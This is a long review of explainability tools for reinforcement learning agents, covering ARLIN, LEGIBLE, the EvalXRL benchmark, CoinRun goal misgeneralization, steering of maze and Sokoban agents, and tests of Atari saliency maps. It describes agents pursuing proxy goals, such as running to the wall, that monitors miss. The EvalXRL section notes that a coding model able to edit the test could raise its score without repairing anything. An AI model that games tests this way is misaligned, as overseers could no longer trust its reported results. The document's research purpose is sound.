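While Vizarel is for agents still in training, ARLIN, a toolkit from the American research organisation MITRE, examines finished ones. *Utilizing Explainability Techniques for Reinforcement Learning Model Assurance* (2023), by Tapley, Gatesman and colleagues, describes how ARLIN runs the agent and records each step, including the reward, the critic's predicted return and the probability the policy gave to its chosen action. It then groups similar steps into clusters, averages these figures for each cluster and draws a graph of how the agent moves between clusters. A developer can trace the graph backwards from a failure to find the actions that led to it.

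Tapley and colleagues tried ARLIN on a publicly available agent for LunarLander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. They found two clusters in which runs ended badly. In one, the critic had predicted a low return and the agent received a low reward, and pictures from the cluster showed the craft hitting the ground hard. In the other, the craft had flown off the screen, and the agent received a low reward even though the critic had predicted a high return.

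The second failure is probably the more valuable find, because a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the critic predicted trouble could catch the crash but would miss the craft that flew away. ARLIN also keeps the direction of the mismatch, so it gives better evidence of overestimation than a plot of absolute errors.

Some of ARLIN's other figures are harder to interpret. Low confidence in an action may mean that the agent had too little training in that situation, that the situation is difficult, or that the choice makes no difference. Tapley and colleagues use the lander as an illustration, but they do not repair the agent or test whether ARLIN helps people find faults. ARLIN would not flag the short-sighted agent, because the agent's critic predicts a reward of 1 and the agent receives 1.

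### Testing an agent with its own rules

A developer needs knowledge of the task from outside the agent to catch an agent whose predictions come true but whose behaviour is still poor. Symmetry is one source of such knowledge, and Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use it in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025). Their method, LEGIBLE, starts by running an agent 600 times and extracting if-then rules from its behaviour. It keeps only rules that match the agent's choices at least 90% of the time.

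One rule from an agent playing Pac-Man was, in effect, "don't go north if there is a wall to the north and no food that way". The same should hold for east, south and west, so LEGIBLE rotates the rule to cover them. It then runs the agent again and overrides any move that breaks one of the new rules. If the total reward rises by a statistically significant amount, the agent had learned the lesson in one direction but not fully in the others. The developer can then see which rule and which symmetry exposed the weakness.

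Tappler and colleagues tested five agents in each of six Pac-Man levels and five simulated driving tasks. For comparison, they also enforced random rules of similar length and number. In Pac-Man, between 8% and 16% of the rule sets based on symmetry revealed a weakness, compared with at most 4% of the random ones. The driving results were mixed:

| Driving task | Rule sets based on symmetry that revealed a weakness | Random rule sets that did |
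|---|---|---|
| Highway | 5% | 14% |
| Highway, fast version | 12% | 20% |
| Merging | 16% | 24% |
| Intersection | 12% | 0% |
| Roundabout | 11% | 6% |

Random rules did better in three of the five tasks. Tappler and colleagues suggest that their symmetries may not suit those tasks, or that the agents generalise well but have other flaws that random rules happen to expose. The lowest figures need some caution because the researchers counted a gain as significant at a threshold of 0.05, which up to 5% of rule sets with no effect could pass by chance. The 5% for the highway task may therefore include few real weaknesses.

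The improvements in reward are more impressive. LEGIBLE combines the helpful rule sets and enforces them together, without retraining the agent. In Pac-Man, this raised average reward by 20% to 52%, whereas training the agents for twice as long made little difference. In the fast highway task, average reward rose from 48.1 to 193.8 with the rules, but only to 74.3 with longer training. Tappler and colleagues give their largest improvement as 273%, though the rise from 48.1 to 193.8 is about 303%. At the intersection, the gain was small, from 11.5 to 12.7.

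LEGIBLE changes the agent's behavior but not its network, so it doesn't explain why the agent failed to learn the general rule. The method also requires the agent to behave well in at least some situations, so that there is good behavior to copy. An agent with a discount factor of 0.3 takes the nearer treasure in every direction, so rotating its rules would only reproduce that behavior.

### Scoring a tool by the repair

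The papers on Vizarel, ARLIN and LEGIBLE demonstrate the tools on different agents, so they do not show which tool is best for a particular fault. EvalXRL, a benchmark that Rachum and colleagues proposed in August 2026, would test several tools on the same deliberately introduced faults. Its repair score is the share of lost performance that a coding model recovers when it tries to fix the agent.

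The coding model would work in a sealed environment with no internet access. It could read and change the agent's code, run experiments, retrain the agent and use the explanation tool as often as its budget allowed. Scoring would take place in a second sealed environment that the model could not alter, because a model that could edit the test might raise the score without repairing anything.

Some of the planted faults involve no mistake in the code. In one, an agent that controls traffic lights trains on quiet periods and then has to manage the rush hour. In another, a flawed reward leads the agent to keep switching the lights to increase the number of vehicles passing per second while the queues grow.

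Each pairing of a tool and a fault would get at least six attempts, and two controls would show how much a tool could improve the score. In the no-method baseline, the coding model would have no explanation tool. In the "cheat oracle", it would receive a plain description of the fault. If the model scored 0.5 without a tool, 0.6 with one and 0.9 with the description, the tool would have raised the score by 0.1, compared with 0.4 for the description.

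The baseline is especially important for the mistaken discount factor. A model that can read the source code may identify 0.3 as unusual and change it without any explanation of the agent's behaviour. If so, even an excellent tool would add little for that fault. Coding models may also have memorised similar bugs from their training data, and Rachum and colleagues plan to test for this by asking the model to identify a bug from a description alone.

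Rachum and colleagues predict that some tools make repair worse, but limiting the repair score to between 0 and 1 could hide evidence of this. If the broken agent averages 1 point, a fault-free agent 9 and the "repaired" agent 0, the formula gives (0 − 1) ÷ (9 − 1), or −0.125, which the limit would raise to 0. They would therefore use the score without the limit to test this prediction.

Temporal-difference error might cause such harm. Suppose an agent has the wrong discount factor, 0.3, and also faces a situation in which rewards depend heavily on chance. The map of its experience correctly shows a cluster of large errors, but the person debugging it blames overestimation and uses up the available time replacing the training algorithm, leaving the discount factor uncorrected.

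Rachum and colleagues cite related evidence from outside reinforcement learning. Haque and others found in 2025 that giving language models full records of a program's execution helped them repair code in only two of six combinations of model and dataset. In ALMANACS, a 2023 benchmark, no method of explaining a language model's behaviour did better than giving no explanation. These results make the prediction reasonable, but they do not test it on a reinforcement learning agent. Rachum and colleagues left that test to a pilot run for a follow-up paper.

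Even if the benchmark had results, it would need to be used carefully to judge visual tools. Rachum and colleagues argue that a tool that fails to help a coding model is unlikely to help a person. That seems doubtful for Vizarel, which relies on people noticing patterns in a picture and exploring them by hand. Rachum and colleagues accept that language models read text differently from how people read images, and propose interviewing about 12 people who know software engineering to find out how far human and model judgements agree.

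## What inspection and moving the coin revealed in CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple platform game. A character starts at the left of a level and has to run and jump past saws, lava and moving enemies to reach a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one sequence of moves. The agent gets a reward only for collecting the coin.

In 2020, researchers inspected a CoinRun agent's network to find out which objects affected its predictions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) moved the coin away from the end of the level and watched where their own agents went.

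### Dividing up a value estimate

The 2020 team trained its network for about 2 billion time steps. At each step, the network received a 64-by-64-pixel image, and it had no memory of earlier images. It produced a probability for each of nine actions and a value estimate. Because the coin is the only reward, this estimate is roughly the predicted chance of finishing the level, slightly discounted for delay.

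The team wanted to divide the estimate into contributions from the objects in the picture. They worked with a hidden layer, the third of five that scan the picture for local patterns. The layer consists of channels, each a grid of numbers showing how strongly a particular pattern is present in each part of the picture.

One way to measure a channel's contribution is to multiply its activity by the slope of the value estimate, which is how fast the estimate rises when that activity increases slightly. This is inaccurate when the effect levels off. Suppose a channel responds to coins, and the estimate rises by 1 point for each unit of activity up to 1 unit and then stays flat. If the activity is 2, the slope is 0, so the measured contribution is 0 even though the coin added 1 point.

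The team used a method called integrated gradients, which takes the average slope on the way from no activity to the actual activity:

attributionᵢ = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂aᵢ)(αa) dα

Here a is the activity of the whole layer, aᵢ is one number in it, and F is the part of the network that turns this activity into a value estimate. The scaling factor α runs from 0 (no activity) to 1 (the actual activity). In the coin example, the slope is 1 for the first half of this range and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by 2 gives 1, the coin's full contribution. The attributions for a layer add up to the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate with no activity in that layer.

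This still leaves a number for every channel at every position, which is too many to read, so the team condensed them with non-negative matrix factorization. The attributions from several thousand pictures form a table X, with a row for each position and a column for each channel. The method finds two smaller tables, W and H, whose product is close to X. Each row of H is a feature, meaning a mix of channels that tend to contribute together, and W gives the strength of each feature at each position. No entry can be negative, so the team first separated the positive attributions from the negative ones.

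The researchers named each feature by looking at the image patches that produced the strongest response. With four features, they found one each for saws, coins, enemies moving left, and anything moving right, whether an enemy or the agent's character.

### Failures with an explanation

The agent failed about 1 level in 200. The team went through several failures step by step and could usually work out the cause. In one, a moving enemy hid a saw while the character was in the air, and the saw reappeared too late to avoid. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, which made the character step off a box and onto an enemy. Many failures happened because the agent had no memory, so an object that left the picture no longer affected its choices. Bad luck often contributed too, because the agent picks its actions at random according to their probabilities. The team chose these examples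 by hand, so they don't show what share of all failures the method could explain.

The researchers also searched for moments when events went much better or worse than the value estimate implied. At one moment, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall in the background activated the coin feature. At another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the crouching character was detected as a saw. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour, and a test record would not have shown them.

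### Removing a feature

A plausible explanation of a failure is weak evidence on its own, so the team tested its features by editing the network. To remove the saw feature, for example, the team took v, the combination of channels that represents saws, and subtracted the component of the activations along v at each position before the next layer received them. Each feature was almost a single channel, so this was close to switching that channel off. If the team had labelled the feature correctly, the edited agent should run into saws and otherwise play as before.

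The team ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused each failure:

| Version | Saws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, saws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

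Removing the saw feature made failures at saws about 34 times as common and hardly changed other failures. Removing the enemy feature had a slightly less selective effect, perhaps because enemies can change direction. These results are much better evidence than a labelled picture, because the labels led to predictions about behaviour that could have been false.

The last row shows that the network must have had other ways of detecting saws besides this feature. Making saws invisible raised failures at saws by 31.83 percentage points, while removing the feature raised them by 12.39, or about 39% as much. The team briefly tried repeating the edit but could not raise this figure above about 50% without damaging the agent's other abilities. A developer who relied on the saw feature to tell whether the agent had detected a saw would sometimes be wrong.

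### The diversity hypothesis

The team found the clearest features in the layer that located objects, and CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects from level to level. They proposed that interpretable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is varied enough at that level of abstraction. An agent trained on only a few levels can do well by memorising irrelevant background details. With many levels, it has to rely on things that matter across levels, such as saws, which people are more likely to recognise.

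To test this, the team trained two networks on each of several numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged independently how often each network's features made sense. The averages were:

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is strong, but it rests on rough ratings. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75%. The researchers could partly guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. They called the results mainly illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven", and they were more confident that variety is necessary for interpretable features than that it is sufficient.

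CoinRun's variety has a gap that matters here. The layout changes from level to level, but the coin is always at the end.

### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but generally went past the coin to the end of the level.

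This is goal misgeneralization, since the agents stayed competent but pursued the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from a failure of capability generalization, in which an agent does nothing sensible in an unfamiliar situation. Goal misgeneralization doesn't require a mistake in the reward. Throughout training, CoinRun rewarded agents for getting the coin and never for reaching the wall.

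Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for an agent to learn the wrong objective in this way. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some substitute objective must correlate with the intended one in training and diverge from it later. Most realistic tasks probably meet both conditions. Which objective the agent learns then depends largely on which is easier to learn, and an agent can keep moving right without recognising a coin.

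They also offer a formal test, which compares two explanations of a run τ. One is that the agent was heading for some goal, and the other is that it was following a fixed rule with no goal. The probability of the run under the first explanation is

p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) η(R),

where the sum covers every possible reward function R and η(R) is the probability assigned to R beforehand. A similar sum over fixed rules gives p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward and p_agt is on average larger than p_dev. On a 20-by-20 grid, Langosco and colleagues constructed runs that headed straight for the place where the goal used to be, and the test put the probability that these were goal-directed above 0.99. For runs that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route, it was about 0.07. The sums quickly become too large to compute for complex tasks, so the test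 is more useful as a definition than as a tool.

A simpler check is to measure the substitute objective directly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this for several games, including one where a mouse collects keys but earns a reward only for opening chests. Some test levels had at most three chests within reach, so a mouse carrying more than three keys was probably putting too much weight on collecting keys. If an agent scores badly on the intended goal but well on the substitute, its low score isn't due to incompetence.

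The raw score can hide the problem, because a character running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 levels. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing "down". Without that comparison, a developer might take the agent's score for partial success. Armstrong and colleagues thought the small difference could come from better avoidance of hazards. In one run, they saw the agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

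Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin far less often when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, and more random placement helped further. Varying the training helped less in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and gradually enlarged that region, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A few coins in completely different places may teach an agent more than many small changes of position.

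Armstrong and colleagues tried a different remedy, a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI. The agent first explored test levels without reward. The method then produced two possible goals, each represented by a picture, so that a person could choose between them. An agent trained on the chosen goal collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. This is a real improvement, but well short of the solution the paper claims.

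### Coins that always come with walls

Moving the coin did not refute the 2020 analysis. The two groups used different versions of CoinRun and different networks, and the 2020 team trained for about ten times as many steps. Its network may have relied on the coin more than the later ones did. But the analysis could not have ruled out that the agent was heading for the end of the level instead of the coin, and the 2020 team had pointed out part of the reason.

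Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view. The 2020 team noted that a network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. It could also ignore the coin and add 2 for the wall. All three networks make the same prediction on every training level, and only a level that separates the two objects tells them apart:

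| Points for coin and wall | Both visible | Coin only | Wall only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and −1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Integrated gradients could in principle distinguish these networks without a new level, because the method examines the calculation as well as its result. But it would need one feature that responded only to coins and another that responded only to walls. The team named its features by looking at pictures from ordinary levels, where coins and walls occur together, so it could easily have given the label "coin" to a feature that responded to a coin beside a wall. The yellow-brown shape that activated the coin feature was also next to a wall, though this may be a coincidence.

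Editing the network on ordinary levels would not have shown whether the agent was seeking the coin or just heading right, either. The team removed the features for saws and enemies, but not the one for coins. If an agent without the coin feature had still finished its levels, it might have been heading right all along, or it might have detected coins another way, as it did with saws. Attribution on training levels therefore can't reliably distinguish between objects that always appear together, but it can suggest which ones to separate in a test.

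Langosco and colleagues ran such a test on their own agent, comparing its value estimates for 950 pictures from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers had also drawn saliency maps over the pixels, which highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin but did not show whether the coin had a small effect.

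### When the actions do not follow the value estimate

The agent's value estimate was therefore tied to the wall at the end. If its actions followed that estimate, the character should stop at the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The estimate peaked just before the wall, but the character went through the wall all 114 times it got that far. The actor had learned to move right rather than to seek the wall that the critic had learned to value.

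The critic's value estimate and the actor's action probabilities can differ because the critic only guides training, and afterwards the agent acts on the actor's probabilities alone. In training, moving right and reaching the wall led to the same place, so nothing corrected the difference. The 2020 team focused on the value estimate, although integrated gradients can also be applied to the action probabilities. A developer who wants to know what an agent will do should examine those probabilities.

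A similar gap appears in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program whose network also produces move probabilities and a predicted result. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. When he corrupted its information about the squares in one winning line, the network often switched to another.

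Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) show in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that this look-ahead does not always determine the move. They worked out which move the network would have chosen after each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the correct move but the final output did not. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the network predicted a better result for the correct move than for the move it chose. Look-ahead was working normally, but later layers shifted the choice towards safer play, often away from a sacrifice. When the researchers altered the network's activity to counter this shift, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. They studied the network without the search that the full program adds, so the full program might not make the same mistakes.

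### Asking for help too late

An agent that could detect an unfamiliar situation might stop and ask for help before going wrong. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea in CoinRun. The agent had trained with the coin at the end of each level, and a second agent, trained on randomly placed coins, stood in for a human supervisor.

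In the first test, the agent asked for help whenever its action probabilities showed high uncertainty. It mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. Asking still improved its score, but asking at random moments worked better because some of the help came early enough to be useful. An anomaly detector that examined the pictures or the network's internal activity did only about as well as asking at random.

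Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers on the moved-coin levels to see how well such a system could do. One received the picture and asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other received only the agent's internal features and asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. This second controller tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

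Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin. Their evidence is indirect, since it shows only that a controller trained to score well did not appear to use the coin. Training a simple classifier to detect the coin from those features would be a more direct test. If they are right, no monitor could tell from those features that the coin has moved.

### Redirecting an agent from the inside

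Researchers have also used what they found inside other agents to change where those agents go. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the routes divided, predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, so the choice depended partly on the layout.

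Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 in one layer, that tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced these channels' activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the dividing point changed in 40% of cases. When the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, the move changed in 11% of cases. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activation values was often enough to send the agent towards a spot with no cheese. Moving the actual cheese redirected the agent more reliably, so the network must have had other ways of finding cheese, just as the CoinRun network had other ways of detecting saws.

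The most detailed accounts concern Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict from an agent's internal activity where it would later walk and push boxes. The probes showed connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move.

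Reading a plan inside an agent does not show that the agent uses it, so Bush and colleagues tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added activity to the network that marked the short route as unused and pointed to the start of the long one. When they edited the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for edits in random directions. It pushed a box the long way in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% for random edits.

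In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of another agent of the same design and found that 59 carried parts of its planned routes. Erasing the stored contents of those 59 channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. The difference wasn't just due to the number erased, because erasing 37 route channels chosen at random lowered it by 41.3%. The researchers also identified the weights that extend a route from one square to the next. Multiplying these weights by 1.4 enabled an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level.

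Even this account is incomplete, since Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the channels, and the 10.5% drop shows that channels outside the planned routes matter too. Knowing how an agent plans also doesn't establish that it is planning for the right goal. In Sokoban, the positions of the boxes and targets vary between levels, which makes it harder for an agent to earn much reward by pursuing a substitute goal such as "go to the right".

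### Retraining the agent

An explanation that is correct for one network may be wrong for another, even if developers train both the same way. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently following colour rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze to find out why.

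A computer image represents yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either colour channel. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered a green line and a yellow gem, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem, though they differed only in the random seed used in training. A preference for green lines over red ones accounted for about 56% of the variation in how the agents chose between the gem and the red line, so the colour channel explains much but not all of their behaviour. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, and a developer who inspected a few of the others would have had no reason to expect it.

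Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that explanations of an agent's behavior may hold only for the particular network examined, although Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kind of route channels in four more separately trained Sokoban agents. Developers still can't assume that an explanation will carry over to a retrained agent, so they need to repeat at least the decisive tests.

### Reading the policy before testing it

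In CoinRun, researchers found the substitute goal by moving the coin. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a case in which researchers inspected the policy before changing the environment. An agent had to cross a small grid to a goal square while avoiding lava, and the layout never changed during training. Its policy was a decision tree that people could read. The tree was good enough for that layout, but anyone reading it could see that it had not captured the general task. When the researchers then moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as they expected. A later version of the policy solved the varied layouts and was still readable.

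The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, though an agent that gets stuck may lack capability instead. Either way, they learned what to change in the test by reading the policy. A tree for a small grid is much easier to read than a network that plays CoinRun from images. With the network, a developer might need to suspect the wall before knowing what to look for.

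## Testing saliency-map explanations of Atari agents

Researchers often use saliency maps to see which parts of an image affect an agent's output. Saulières lists 32 works on such maps for reinforcement learning agents, and most of the experiments used games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The agents play from raw pixels, so nobody can tell from the score whether an agent is using the ball, the opponent or something in the background.

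### Blurring one region at a time

The best-known method for Atari agents comes from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. To find out whether the area around a pixel matters, they blur that area, feed the altered picture to the network and measure how far its output moves. The altered picture is

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M,

where I is the original picture and A is a blurred copy of it. The mask M is close to 1 at the chosen pixel and fades towards 0 around it, so the result is blurry at that spot and sharp elsewhere. The saliency of the spot is

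S = ½ Σ (zₐ − z′ₐ)²,

where zₐ is the score the network gives to action a for the original picture and z′ₐ is its score for the altered one. The network then converts these scores into probabilities. Suppose the scores for up, stay and down are 2, 1 and 0.5, and blurring the ball changes them to 1, 1 and 1.5. The saliency of the ball is ½ × (1² + 0² + 1²), or 1.

Greydanus and colleagues repeat this for every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurs for an 80-by-80-pixel picture. They make a separate map for the critic from changes in its value estimate. They chose blurring because a grey square would add new edges to the picture, whereas blurring the ball should only make its position less certain.

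### What the maps seemed to show

In Pong, two players bat a ball back and forth with paddles. Greydanus and colleagues studied an agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming high. But as the ball approached, the saliency maps highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had instead learned a precise series of moves that worked against this predictable opponent.

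That may be right, but the map alone is weak evidence for it. The agent had a memory, and the researchers blurred only the current frame. An agent that was following the ball from earlier frames might hardly react to a blurred ball in the current one.

Greydanus and colleagues also built agents that relied on the wrong cue. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that gave away the move a strong expert agent would probably make, and trained new agents to imitate the expert. Control agents received random hints. The two groups played so similarly that the researchers could not tell them apart by watching, but the maps clearly showed that one group depended on the hints. This is good evidence that blurring can detect a strong dependence on a fixed spot. However, the researchers had planted the cue and knew where to look. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*,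 point out that this was the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified a map.

The maps were also useful for debugging weak agents. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the player eats dots in a maze and must avoid ghosts, several partly trained agents seemed to track the corridors and ignore the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that an agent caught by a ghost received zero rather than a penalty. The missing penalty might explain the behavior, but they did not report adding one and retraining the agent to see whether it then avoided ghosts.

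### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers test such readings. Of 90 papers, 11 used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. These papers made 46 claims, and 40 of them offered an explanation of what the agent was doing. Only three of the 46 claims (7%) had further experimental support. None of the eight claims from Greydanus and colleagues had been tested.

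In two of the three experiments, researchers altered the game. For example, one group suspected that an agent had memorised its route in Ms. Pac-Man, so they placed an extra pellet beside the route. The agent passed the pellet without eating it. In the other experiment, researchers ran an agent that seemed not to have learned that low oxygen was dangerous in a submarine game, and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

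Some of the other claims would be hard to test at all. One was that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating a claim in a form that can fail:

*a set of objects is salient, so the agent has learned a particular representation, which results in a particular behaviour.*

A researcher can then change the game and check whether the saliency pattern changes with it. Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. Toybox draws the new frame from the changed game state, so researchers don't edit the pixels directly.

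### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall, so the ball bounces above the wall and removes many bricks quickly. In one frame from Atrey and colleagues' agent, the tunnel was highly salient, which fits the popular explanation that agents learn to aim at tunnels.

They restated the explanation as a claim that the agent recognises a partly finished tunnel and moves the paddle to send the ball there. If the agent does this wherever the tunnel is, moving the tunnel should also move the bright patch on the saliency map.

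Atrey and colleagues first reflected the bricks from left to right, and the saliency pattern did not move with them. This result alone was inconclusive because the reflection also changed the tunnel's position relative to the ball. They then reflected the ball and paddle as well, producing a mirror image of the original scene, but the saliency pattern still was not mirrored.

Next, they shifted the wall sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. To test whether this was because the paddle was on the right, they moved the ball and paddle to the far left. If closeness to the paddle had caused the difference, the pattern should have reversed, but the saliency was still not symmetrical. Much of the tunnel's saliency therefore depended on its position on the screen.

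This rules out the claim that the agent treats all tunnels alike, but the agent might still have learned to aim at tunnels on one side only. Atrey and colleagues measured saliency after each change, not where the agent sent the ball. Counting how often the ball entered the moved tunnel would have tested the behavioural part of the claim.

### The score and the enemies in Amidar

Amidar is a game like Pac-Man in which the player has to cover every passage while avoiding enemies. The score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues suspected that the agent used the score to track its position on a memorised route. They altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with a random number at the same intervals, keeping it fixed for the whole game, and counting down from 3,000.

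All four changes affected the reward the agent collected over 1,000 steps, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score over time stayed close to the original. When saliency was measured by masking whole objects, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and the highest value accounts for only about 7% of the variation. When saliency was measured by blurring, the correlations were between −0.10 and −0.02.

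The saliency map correctly highlighted the score, since altering the score harmed the agent's play. Ordinary testing would have missed this dependence because the score always rises as usual in such tests. But the map showed little about how the agent used the score or which changes would do the most harm.

A further experiment concerned the enemies, which seemed more salient when they were close to the player. Atrey and colleagues measured this relation in recorded play, then moved the enemies nearer and farther away. These are the correlations between distance and saliency for the blur method, where a negative number means that nearer enemies were more salient:

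| Enemy | Recorded play | After moving the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

In the recorded play, all five enemies fit the hypothesis weakly, so Atrey and colleagues go too far when they describe these results as showing no correlation. When they moved the enemies, only the first still showed a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, and that effect was small. Something else that varied with distance, such as where the player was on the board, may have produced most of the original pattern. Someone who only watched the recordings could easily have concluded that distance was the cause.

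Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are "an exploratory tool rather than an explanatory tool". Researchers can use a map to form a hypothesis about an agent, but they need an experiment to confirm it.

### Pictures the game could never draw

Blurring is part of the problem because it creates pictures that the game cannot produce. An Atari game draws each picture from an underlying state, such as the positions of the ball and the bricks, and no state produces a blurred ball. The network is trained only on pictures that the game can draw, so training does not ensure a sensible output for a blurred one. If blurring the ball changes the output a great deal, the ball may matter to the agent, or the network may be reacting strangely to the blur.

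Moving the ball in the game's state avoids this problem because the game draws a sharp ball in its new place. The scene may still be unfamiliar to the agent, though. For example, an agent that always digs its tunnel on one side of the wall may never have seen a tunnel on the other side.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, found that how the picture is altered makes a large difference. They compared five saliency-map methods on 1,000 states from each of four games. Starting from a fully obscured picture, they uncovered the most salient pixels first and measured how quickly the agent's output recovered. No method did well in every version of this test. When they obscured the picture with random colours and measured how much better the chosen action was than the alternatives, maps made of random numbers beat all five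 methods in two of the games. Changing the colour or noise used to make the maps improved some results, but those maps then did poorly on pictures obscured in black.

The same concern applies to image classifiers. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that replacing pixels with a fixed value can distort tests of saliency maps, so researchers have tried replacements that resemble the model's usual inputs.

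### Scoring only the chosen action

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) identifies another fault in the original formula, which adds up changes to every action's score. In the earlier example, blurring the ball turned the agent's preference from up to down and gave a saliency of 1. Suppose blurring the background instead raises all three scores by 1. The saliency would be ½ × (1² + 1² + 1²), or 1.5, so the background would look more important than the ball even though every action keeps the same probability.

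Their method, SARFA, explains only the action the agent chose:

S = 2KΔp ÷ (K + Δp)

Δp is the fall in the probability of that action, and K = 1 ÷ (1 + D), where D measures how much the relative probabilities of the other actions change. Blurring the background leaves Δp at 0, so the saliency is 0. Blurring the ball lowers the probability of moving up from 0.63 to 0.27 and gives a K of about 0.89, so the saliency is about 0.51.

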